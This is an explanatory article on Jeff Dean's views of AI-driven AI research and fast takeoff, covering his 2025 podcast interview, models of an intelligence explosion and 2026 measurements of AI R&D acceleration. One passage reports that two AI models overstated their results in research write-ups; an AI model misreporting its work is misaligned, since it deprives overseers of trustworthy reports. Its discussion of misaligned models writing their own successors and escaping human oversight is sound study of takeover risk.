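# Jeff Dean on AI improving AI and fast takeoff

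## What Dean said in the February 2025 interview

Jeff Dean is a computer scientist who joined Google in 1999, when it had about 25 employees, and later became its chief scientist. Noam Shazeer, who first joined in 2000, co-invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Both men were leading the development of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them together. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. Dean left that August to found a startup called Discovery Loop, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind shakeup*.

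Most of the conversation, which lasts more than two hours, is about chips and model design. But Patel raised several times the question of whether AI that speeds up AI research could cause a sudden jump to machines far more capable than people.

The scenario begins with a *feedback loop* in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more with the next round. The loop becomes *recursive self-improvement* when the system doing the research becomes better at research. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this idea in 1965, arguing that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines and so leave human intelligence far behind. In a *fast takeoff*, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in months or a few years. An AI system is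 *misaligned* if it pursues aims other than those its developers intended.

These ideas often come up together, but someone can accept one and doubt the next. A feedback loop might run for years without causing an explosion, and an explosion might produce a system that does just what its developers wanted. So it matters which idea Dean was agreeing with at each point.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025) came out on 12 February 2025, but Patel almost certainly recorded it in the week of 16 December 2024. Dean twice mentions that 15,000 people were at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, "last week". The conference ran from 10 to 15 December and had 16,777 in-person registrations (NeurIPS, 2024). Dean also says that Google released its Deep Research tool "like a week ago", and Citron (2024) announced it on 11 December in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental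 model in Gemini*. So when Dean talks about what models cannot yet do, he means the models of late 2024.

### The question about an explosion

The loop of AI improving AI first comes up in the chapter "A new architecture every day?" of *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, the transcript on Patel's site. Patel pointed out that each larger model costs far more to train, but that a model that discovers better algorithms makes its successor cheaper. He asked how far that could go.

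Dean liked the idea of AI helping to improve AI. He said that better algorithms, model designs and training data contribute at least as much to each new generation as hardware and scale do. His researchers already tried many ideas on small models and then tested the good ideas on larger models. He said it would be "really, really good" if they could do this 100 times faster while "just gently steering" an automated search. Shazeer added the caveat that experiments at the largest scale would not speed up.

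Patel then described a strong version of fast takeoff, in which Gemini 3 takes two years, the next jump of equal size takes six months, the one after that takes three months, and the next takes only one. (If the gaps kept halving from six months, they would total no more than a year however many generations followed, which is why gaps shrinking like this would amount to an explosion.) He asked what would stop this from leading to superhuman intelligence much sooner than people expect. Dean responded by talking about chips. He wanted to automate most of their design, but noted that manufacturing them would still take months.

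Patel asked again in the chapter "Automated chips and intelligence explosion". He granted that an explosion of capabilities was "not a sure thing" and asked only whether it was possible.

"Quite possibly," said Shazeer.

Dean said "Yeah" and then talked about reliability. He said models could break a problem into five or ten steps and often get them right, and he hoped for models that could manage hundreds. He called that "an amazing improvement" but said "We're not there yet".

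Dean's "Yeah" is weak evidence that he agreed, because he starts other answers with the same word even when the question doesn't call for a yes or no. Asked later why a looser, more organic model design would be a good idea, he begins "Yeah, this notion of". In the passage about steps, he describes a milestone that would make models much more useful, but he never says that passing it would set off an explosion. The answer also fits what he told Patel earlier, in "What will 2027 models do?", when Patel suggested that he was underselling automated engineers: "I just don't like to hype things that aren't done yet."

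The rest of the conversation offers better evidence that Dean took the feedback loop seriously. He spoke throughout as an engineer who expected to build it and wanted it to work. In "All of Google in one model", Shazeer said they would need a million automated researchers to invent everything they had been discussing. "It's going to be great," Dean replied. When Patel added that such a model would tell its makers how to improve it, Dean joked about "Blob 2.0".

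### Two camps, and the view from the middle

Patel returned to the subject in the chapter "Fast takeoff and superalignment" and described two scenarios. In one, AI improves slowly over two decades, and developers fix their mistakes as they go. In the other, the feedback loop turns a fairly good machine-learning researcher into a superhuman intelligence between Gemini 4 and Gemini 5, and those two years become "the most important years in human history". He asked how they should change the way they worked if the second scenario was plausible.

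Shazeer said he had stopped cleaning his garage because he was waiting for the robots. He described himself as "more in the second camp", expecting "a lot of acceleration".

Dean did not pick one of the options. He said models were getting substantially better with each generation and that this would "probably" not slow down over the next few. He talked about the good they could do in education and healthcare. He also named misinformation and the automated hacking of computer systems as harms, and said Google's principles for responsible AI were a good framework for handling the trade-offs.

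Dean and Shazeer differed again later, in the section "World compute demand in 2030". Shazeer predicted that world GDP would rise about a hundredfold. Dean said he was "not sure I agree completely", though he thought that getting even partway there would take a great deal of computing power. In his introduction to the episode, Patel attributed the boldest claims to Shazeer alone, saying that he "just bites every bullet".

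Dean's list of harms did not satisfy Patel, who was worried about a mistake that nobody could reverse. A company can retrain a chatbot that spreads misinformation, but Patel feared that a misaligned model might write code for its successors while optimizing for some other objective. A couple of years later, there might be millions of copies of a programmer as good as Dean, all descended from that model. Shazeer answered that developers have to be "more and more careful" as systems grow more powerful.

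Dean began by describing two extreme views. One is that AI systems will be so much better than humans at everything that people will be "kind of overwhelmed". The other is that the systems will be amazing and "we don't have to worry about them at all". He said, "I think I'm somewhere in the middle."

Dean objected to both extremes because, he said, each treats the human role as laissez-faire, as if people will simply let AI develop along whatever path it takes. Dean, who had co-authored a paper called "Shaping AI", thought people could steer its use towards the benefits they want and, "as much as we can", away from an outcome in which "the computer will take over and have unlimited control". Policy and technical safeguards might both help with this. He called it "an engineering problem" and compared it to writing software for aircraft.

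Dean placed himself "somewhere in the middle" because he rejects the assumption, common to both extremes, that the outcome is out of human hands. He gave no probability of disaster, and his reasons don't suggest that he meant a moderate one. The first extreme contains two claims, that AI will far surpass people at everything and that people will be overwhelmed as a result. Dean did not say whether he doubted both or only the second. Someone could expect a fast takeoff and still share his position if they thought people could steer it.

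### A million evil Jeff Deans

Patel objected that an aircraft does not redesign itself. Shazeer replied that language models could check the output of other language models, since analyzing text seems easier than writing it. Patel then asked Dean and Shazeer to imagine an evil version of one of themselves, copied a million times. He thought this might be worse than any other risk, except perhaps nuclear war.

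"Where do we get the training data?" said Dean.

It was a joke, and Patel then asked what they would want to know for certain before letting Gemini 4 help with AI research. Dean said the system could explore ideas for new algorithms, but people would decide which of them to adopt. He said Google could then benefit from a system that could "kind of self-improve with human oversight", without letting it go "full-on self-improving" unsupervised. He added that safety was "not an easy problem by any means", but that he thought it was possible to make these systems safe.

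At the end of the exchange, Shazeer said that the goal was to empower people, and that letting somebody use the technology to create a million evil software engineers would not do that, because those engineers would hurt others. "So I'm against that," he said, and Dean added, "Me too." Dean was agreeing about the danger of a person misusing a model, whereas Patel had been asking about a model that turns out to have the wrong aims. Dean's reply to Patel's worry was his earlier one about human oversight.

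### Who said what

Several transcripts of the interview are in circulation, and they do not agree on the speakers. CEO Interviews's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025) gives some of the most important lines to the wrong man:

| Remark | Speaker in Patel | Speaker in CEO Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Quite possibly" | Shazeer | (missing) |
| The uncleaned garage and "a lot of acceleration" | Shazeer | Dean |
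| "Somewhere in the middle" | Dean | Dean |
| Safety as "an engineering problem" | Dean | Shazeer |
| AI checking AI output as a solution to control problems | Shazeer | Dean |
| A human in charge when AI explores research ideas | Dean | Shazeer |

Patel's transcript is the more reliable one, because he conducted the interview and the other version has an obvious error. In that version, part of Patel's question, the passage about the most important years in human history, appears under Shazeer's name. Anyone who relied on it would think that Dean expected rapid acceleration and that it was Shazeer who talked about engineering safe systems.

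Metacast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* doesn't name the speakers and omits Dean's "Yeah", so "Quite possibly" runs straight into his answer about steps, and the two men's words read as one person's. Chapter titles are a more reliable guide than timestamps. Even in Patel's transcript, the timestamps jump from 1:21 to 1:36 in the middle of the safety discussion and later go backwards.

Summaries of the interview can omit Dean's position. *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), a listener's notes from the day of release, includes six technical points from Dean, but its only remark about safety is Shazeer's point about models checking text.

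### "Plausible, but no doom"

Dean welcomed the prospect of automated research and discussed how to supervise a system that improves itself, so it is fair to say he considered the feedback loop plausible. The evidence that he considered an intelligence explosion plausible is much weaker. The only direct evidence is a single "Yeah" after Shazeer's "Quite possibly", before the subject changed. Dean did not reject the possibility, but it was Shazeer who clearly affirmed it.

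The slogan "No doom" overstates Dean's optimism. He said that making these systems safe was possible, but he did not say that it would happen by itself or that AI companies were sure to manage it. He called it extreme to think that people will be overwhelmed, but he put the belief that there is nothing to worry about at the other extreme. He also named a computer takeover as something to steer away from.

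A more accurate summary is that Dean thinks AI can speed up its own development, and that people can keep the process safe if they stay in charge of it and do some difficult engineering. Patel's question about ever-shorter gaps between generations was about speed, which Dean didn't directly forecast. The closest he came was saying that he saw no slowdown over the next few generations, and steady progress of that kind is compatible with a fast takeoff or with none.

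## Arguments about how fast the loop can run

Dean described to Patel how researchers at Google find improvements and which steps take the most time, though he gave no forecast. His description is enough to work out roughly what automation could and could not speed up.

### Searching at a thousandth of full scale

When an idea works on small models, researchers test it again at medium scale and then in larger experiments. They then add a batch of improvements to the recipe for the next full-size model. Dean told Patel that it was very helpful to have a test problem at a thousandth of full scale, try 100,000 ideas on it, and scale up the promising ones. He hoped to run this search 100 times faster, with people steering it instead of "hand-babysitting lots of experiments".

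It makes sense to try so many ideas because most fail. Shazeer said that even a brilliant researcher's idea that seems certain to work has about a 2% chance of working. Patel supposed that the world's researchers had a 10% chance each year of finding something as important as the Transformer, and asked what would happen if there were a thousand times as many of them. Simple multiplication gives about 100 such breakthroughs a year. "A breakthrough a day?" Dean suggested, and Shazeer said "Maybe." But the multiplication works only if the extra researchers don't repeat one another's discoveries and have enough computers to test their ideas.

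Even small experiments use a lot of computing power when there are enough of them. If "scale" here means computing power, 100,000 experiments at a thousandth of full scale use as much as 100 full-size training runs. Dean was probably picking round numbers, but a lab that automated this search might still run short of chips well before it ran out of ideas to test.

### The steps that stay slow

Shazeer cautioned that at the final, largest scale, researchers still end up with a single experiment to learn from, and the best they can do is put brilliant people in a room to figure out why it is or isn't working. Dean replied that more and better hardware would help with that.

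A step like this is a *bottleneck*. Nobody can hurry it, so it limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose a new generation of models takes 24 months, and researchers spend 20 of them searching for improvements and four on the full-size training run. If the search becomes 100 times faster, it takes about six days, but the generation still takes a little over four months, so the whole process is less than six times faster.

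New chips take longer. Dean said that about 150 people spend 12 to 18 months designing one, and that manufacturing a leading-edge chip then takes another three to five months. He wanted a few people and an automated search to do the design work much faster, though this would not shorten manufacturing. Faster design might also make the chips better, because designers currently have to guess which algorithms will matter two or more years ahead. Dean thought they might need to look only six to nine months ahead.

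Patel concluded that a loop that included new chips could not run faster than that, but he pointed out that AI would also be developing new algorithms in the meantime. Shazeer and Dean both said that this algorithmic work "can move fast". Dean added that new algorithms can run on existing chips, so he did not think chip manufacturing limited the speed of every improvement. The computing power available for experiments and the length of training runs limit how fast software can improve.

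### Dean and Li at Stanford

Dean returned to the subject on 28 October 2026, at a Stanford conference on people's anxieties about AI. Stanford HAI's *Confronting Our AI Future* (2026) lists him as a keynote speaker and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, as a co-chair. By then he was running Discovery Loop, which aims to automate experiments, starting with machine-learning research. After his talk, Li questioned him for about half an hour.

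Li complained that Silicon Valley uses "recursive self-improvement" too loosely, according to DeepTech's *Jeff Dean对话李飞飞* (2026), a Chinese report on her conversation with Dean. Machine-learning researchers have worked for decades on systems that improve with experience, and she wanted to know what was different now.

Dean answered with the example of an AI system that could try out many designs for a model that reads MRI scans and keep the most accurate ones. The imaging model would keep improving, but the system proposing the designs would be no better at research than when it started. Dean counted this as self-improvement but not, strictly, as recursive self-improvement.

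Li applied the distinction to people. Someone who ruins their first omelette and makes an edible one on the tenth attempt has improved at making omelettes. Li asked whether it would be recursive if the practice also changed the brain in ways that made the person a better learner. Dean thought that people improve in both ways, and that learning how to learn is what matters for recursive self-improvement.

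She also asked whether the process had physical limits, and why people talked about it as if it would never end. Dean first explained how automation would save time. If an experiment finishes at 2 a.m., a researcher may not see the result until 8, while an automated system can analyze it and start the next experiment at once. A system could also combine the results of different teams, which would otherwise lose time coordinating. But computers still have to train the models, and the system still has to store and analyze the results before it can choose the next experiment. Dean thought it unrealistic to expect the loop to speed up without limit.

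The gain from automation depends heavily on how long the useful experiments take. If the experiment in Dean's overnight example began at 8 the previous morning, it ran for 18 hours and was followed by a six-hour wait. Removing the wait would let a lab run a third more experiments of that length. For an experiment that takes ten minutes, removing a six-hour wait would let the lab run 37 times as many.

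### A limit on speed can still allow a fast takeoff

Dean rejected unlimited acceleration, which is a much stronger claim than a fast takeoff. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 24 months, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. The gaps are 24, 12, 6 and 3 months and so on, and they never add up to more than 48 months. Infinitely many generations would then arrive within four years, which is impossible.

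Now suppose that no generation can take less than four months, which is about how long a leading-edge chip spends in the factory. The gaps are then 24, 12, 6, 4, 4 and so on. The table gives the number of months until each generation arrives.

| Generation | Pace never changes | Gaps halve, four-month minimum | Gaps halve without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
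| 3 | 72 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 96 | 46 | 45 |
| 6 | 144 | 54 | 47.25 |
| 10 | 240 | 70 | just under 48 |

With the minimum, the process settles at three generations a year, six times the starting pace of one every two years. If it took six generations to get from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI, that would take four and a half years instead of the twelve it would take at the starting pace. A bottleneck therefore rules out infinite speed but not a fast takeoff. The length of the bottleneck matters a great deal, though. If the minimum were a year, the pace would only double and the six generations would take seven years.

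The example assumes that every generation brings an equal gain. If each brought half the gain of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first gain, however quickly the generations came. So a forecast also has to include an estimate of how quickly improvements become harder to find, and most of the theoretical work is on this question.

### An explosion without new chips

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether better software alone could keep speeding up AI progress once AI can do all the work of AI researchers. They assumed that the world's stock of computer hardware stops growing at that point. They concluded that software alone plausibly could, and that much more capable systems might follow within months.

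The argument depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in power each time the total research effort behind it doubles. Once AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If *r* is more than one, the work needed for the next doubling grows by less than the workforce does, so the next doubling comes sooner. With *r* at two, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before. If *r* is one, the doublings come at a steady pace, and if it is a half, each takes twice as long as the last.

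For image recognition, Eth and Davidson used an estimate of *r* from the research group Epoch AI of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson then allowed for improvements that these figures don't include, such as better fine-tuning and new abilities, and arrived at a best guess of about 1 to 4, which they stressed was highly uncertain. They expected *r* to fall eventually, since there must be a limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do, but they saw no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability.

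Computing power was growing throughout the period these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips to experiment on. Eth and Davidson acknowledged this and suggested ways around it. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. AI researchers could design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. Labs could also rely on small experiments, as Dean wants to. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

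They also discussed how long it takes to train each generation. More efficient algorithms could make training runs progressively shorter, which would reduce the four-month minimum in the example above. But the more of that efficiency a developer uses to train a larger model, the less is left to shorten the run, and the largest gains in ability may come from training larger models.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

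Davidson has called the shortage of computing power "the best objection" to a software explosion, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where he goes on to argue against it. The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious the objection is. They described progress in algorithms with this equation:

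$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $\dot{A}$ is how fast it rises. $F$ combines computing power for research, $K$, with the labour of human and AI researchers, $L$. The number $\phi$ shows whether improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, $\lambda$ allows for researchers getting in each other's way, and $\theta$ is a scaling factor.

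The most important factor is how easily labour can replace computing power within $F$, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is above one, a lab with enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. An explosion then requires $\phi + \lambda > 1$, which is much the same condition as Eth and Davidson's *r* being above one. When σ is below one, the fixed supply of chips caps research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires $\phi > 1$, so it would happen even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu found that fairly implausible.

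Suppose that computing power and labour start out equally important, and a lab gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. Its effective research effort rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, but doesn't quite double if σ is 0.5. In the second case, the lab still gets faster, but the speedup happens only once.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, so they could look at how far the labs shifted from researchers to computing power. Their first model gave the figure of 2.58, which favours an explosion. Their second model assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so the important quantity is the number of near-full-scale experiments a lab can run. It gave about zero, which would mean that extra researchers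 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither figure deserves much confidence. The study had only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked data on how much computing power the labs used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the labs used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warned that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if that ratio had changed. The study does show that the answer depends on whether small experiments remain informative as models grow.

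The second model also implies that Dean's method does not make an explosion any more likely, because its benefit, though huge, comes once and then stays the same. A lab that can learn what it needs from experiments at a thousandth of full scale can run a thousand times as many. If it uses a third as much computing power on research as on training, that is still only about 333 experiments, far fewer than 100,000. Further acceleration would require AI to get better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help either, since they make the experiments and the full-size models more powerful in the same proportion. Eth and Davidson conceded a version of this point in a footnote, writing that tests on models the size of GPT-3 might reveal little about a future "GPT-12".

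### What the loop would have to improve

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, shares Li's complaint about the term. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of his keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, he said that a company claiming recursive self-improvement might mean almost anything. Its system might have tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked, which he called "glorified hyperparameter search" (hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training a model). Or it might have replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He took the companies' plans seriously and thought some form of recursive self-improvement was achievable, but he denied that superintelligence would follow more or less automatically.

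One of his reasons is that many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, no matter how clever its inventor is. This is a good argument against expecting AI to transform medicine quickly, but such obstacles don't slow down a loop whose experiments all run on computers. DeepTech reported that Discovery Loop chose to begin with machine learning and hardware design for that reason.

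Narayanan's other reason was that AI is much better at tasks where a computer can check the answer. He therefore expected self-improvement to bring large gains in areas such as speed and efficiency, but doubted that it would do the same for creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly. He hypothesized that language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections between distant fields that mark the great discoveries, and he wanted experiments to test this.

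Li raised a similar doubt with Dean at Stanford. Newton and Einstein did not need to run large numbers of experiments, and she wondered whether a system built around experiments could do their kind of work. Dean saw no sharp boundary between the two kinds of work, and thought an automated system could propose theories to explain its data and keep looking for simpler ones.

Dean also said that AI could now solve very hard mathematics problems, but that some of its proofs ran to hundreds of pages of computer code in which people might find no elegant idea. These recent successes make Narayanan's doubts about creativity look weaker, but they also fit his distinction, because a computer can check a proof. A computer can also check the results of much of the search that Dean wants to automate, since every small-scale experiment gives an idea a score.

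## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Dean made some forecasts about what AI would soon do for researchers and engineers, but they concern individual tasks. A lab could have very capable assistants without making faster progress overall. Evidence about the pace of research has to come from the labs themselves, and some was available by late 2026.

### How Dean's forecasts turned out

In December 2024, Patel asked what a Google researcher's work would look like in a year or two. Dean imagined asking a system to try an idea "similar to the one in this paper" but with a different network design. The system would write the experimental code, and the researcher would look it over and say "run that". He thought a lot of progress towards this was plausible within a year or two.

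By July 2026 Dean was describing how he and his longtime colleague Sanjay Ghemawat had used agents to speed up some of the basic code that other programs rely on. The agents measured how fast the code ran, changed it and repeated the cycle, according to 张's *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean*, a Chinese report of Dean's interview with the startup investor Y Combinator.

Dean had also said he hoped models would go from answering ten-step problems perfectly 80% of the time to answering problems of 100 to 1,000 steps perfectly 90% of the time, though he gave no date. If every step is equally likely to fail and one failure ruins the answer, 80% on ten steps means one failure in about 45 steps. Reaching 90% requires one failure in about 950 steps on 100-step problems, and one in about 9,500 on 1,000-step problems. A system that can catch and fix its own mistakes could make more of them and still reach 90%.

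The July interview doesn't make clear whether models had got there. Dean said that agents could now work for days or even weeks on some problems. One of his examples was rewriting a program in another language, where the original program serves as a very clear specification. But 张 said it was common for agents to go off track after 30 or 40 steps. Dean's suggested remedies included exploring several routes at once and having another model discard the bad ones.

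In May 2025, at an event that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital recorded as *LIVE*, an audience member asked Dean how far away an AI was that could work around the clock at the level of a junior engineer. Dean said "Not that far," and when the host pressed him for a date, he said it was "probably possible in the next year-ish". He added that, besides writing code, such a system would need to run tests, track down performance problems and use the same tools as human engineers.

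Asked about this in July 2026, Dean said that it depended on how one defined a junior engineer, but that he had basically been right. He said models had learned to do complex tasks faster than he expected. This was his own assessment, and nobody can check it more strictly without an agreed definition. He then predicted that in 2027 machine-learning systems would increasingly improve themselves by running many automated experiments. A month later he founded Discovery Loop to build such systems.

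### Why a 50% time horizon can't test a 90% forecast

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks performance on long tasks more precisely. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

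This is strong evidence that Dean was right to expect longer tasks, but it does not show that he was right about reliability. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks of 14 and a half hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about an hour. Extending the curve METR fitted to the model's results gives a 90% success rate only on tasks of about 14 minutes. There is also no fixed way to convert hours into Dean's steps, since an hour's work might involve five steps or a hundred.

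METR's latest tests also included tasks that a computer cannot easily score. One was to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. But designing good evaluations is part of an AI researcher's job, and a long time horizon on coding tasks is weak evidence that a model can do it.

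### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR also studied the pace of progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staffing, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

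The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure might arise because the index scores Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said that neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising.

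Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thought the unreleased internal models ruled this out.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions included METR's reasons for crediting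 AI, so readers largely have to trust the 80% estimate.

If the estimate that AI progress has doubled in speed is about right, Anthropic's researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and only software has sped up, software progress must be three times as fast for total progress to be twice as fast.

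Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumed that these matter about equally and that AI speeds up only the labour. Under these assumptions, the labour speed-up must be the square of the speed-up in software progress, so tripling the pace of software progress requires labour to be nine times as fast. She gave a range of four to nine times, then raised her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

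Cotra's formula sets the elasticity of substitution at one, which is between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If the lower estimate is correct, extra labour alone could not have caused the speedup.

Anthropic may have added computing power for experiments too. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that when researchers suddenly get more done, their company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Allowing for this, he put AI's share of the acceleration below half. In one formula he used, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The extra chips could still be called an indirect effect of AI, since AI made them worth buying. But they can't contribute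 to the kind of software explosion Eth and Davidson describe, which has to run on a fixed stock of hardware.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objected that the benchmarks consist of problems whose answers a computer can check, and that developers use reinforcement learning to train models on this kind of problem. Higher scores therefore don't show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. He also pointed to the redactions, and to Anthropic's plan to go public that month at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. He described the report as commissioned by Anthropic, although METR said it took no payment beyond free use of the company's models.

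Salvaggio is right about the scope of the result, and METR limited its own estimate to well-specified tasks. But his argument explains why scores began to rise faster only if Anthropic's training moved closer to the benchmarks after October 2025, which the redactions make hard for outsiders to rule out.

### What the labs report about themselves

Narrower measures give much larger numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026, as Tom's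 Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* reported. Such a speedup helps a lab only to the extent that slow code was limiting its work.

The evidence from Google DeepMind, the lab that makes Gemini, is weaker. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November 2026 that recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives no figure from him for how much faster this made the work. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks that autumn, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

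The article takes its numbers from Google's safety report on one of those models, Gemini 4 Argon. AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. In December 2024, Dean told Patel that AI produced 25% of the characters in new code at Google. The two figures count different things, but the change is clearly large. Engineers still directed the work, however, and about 88% of code changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

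### Taking the people out

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI could do research without that direction. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. The models had never seen the human method, so they could not recall it. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

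The score makes this test more informative than a pass or fail, but the test covers only one invention, and a lab would spend far more than a few thousand dollars looking for an important one. The test also goes out of date quickly. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

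In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to that year's NeurIPS conference. Without seeing the papers, the agents had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results. The papers' authors then judged the work. The agents managed all the engineering on two such questions, but the papers' authors rejected both results. According to Salvaggio, the agents responded poorly to feedback and kept going when an approach had plainly failed.

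Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, persisting with a failed approach is a different kind of mistake from writing bad code. In a real lab, each further experiment on that approach would take chips away from other ideas.

### AlphaEvolve and AlphaChip

Google had used AI to improve the tools of AI research well before Gemini 4. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. Automated tests score each version, and the system builds on the best ones. Google reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training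 time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve, which is based on Gemini, cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so Gemini did help speed up its own development. But a 1% saving shortens a hundred-day training run by only one day. AlphaEvolve also needs people to choose a problem and supply a test that scores the answers, and choosing the problem was part of what Kirgis and colleagues' agents had difficulty with.

AlphaChip, which uses reinforcement learning to arrange the large components of a computer chip, has a more contested history. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, including Dean, reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it could produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts in under six hours. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method in 2023 and found that older techniques often did better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued that the *Nature* paper left out details needed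 to check it and made inadequate comparisons.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the 2023 study had skipped the step in which AlphaChip practises on other chips, and had given AlphaChip far less computing power. They also pointed out that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips. *Nature* reviewed the original AlphaChip paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

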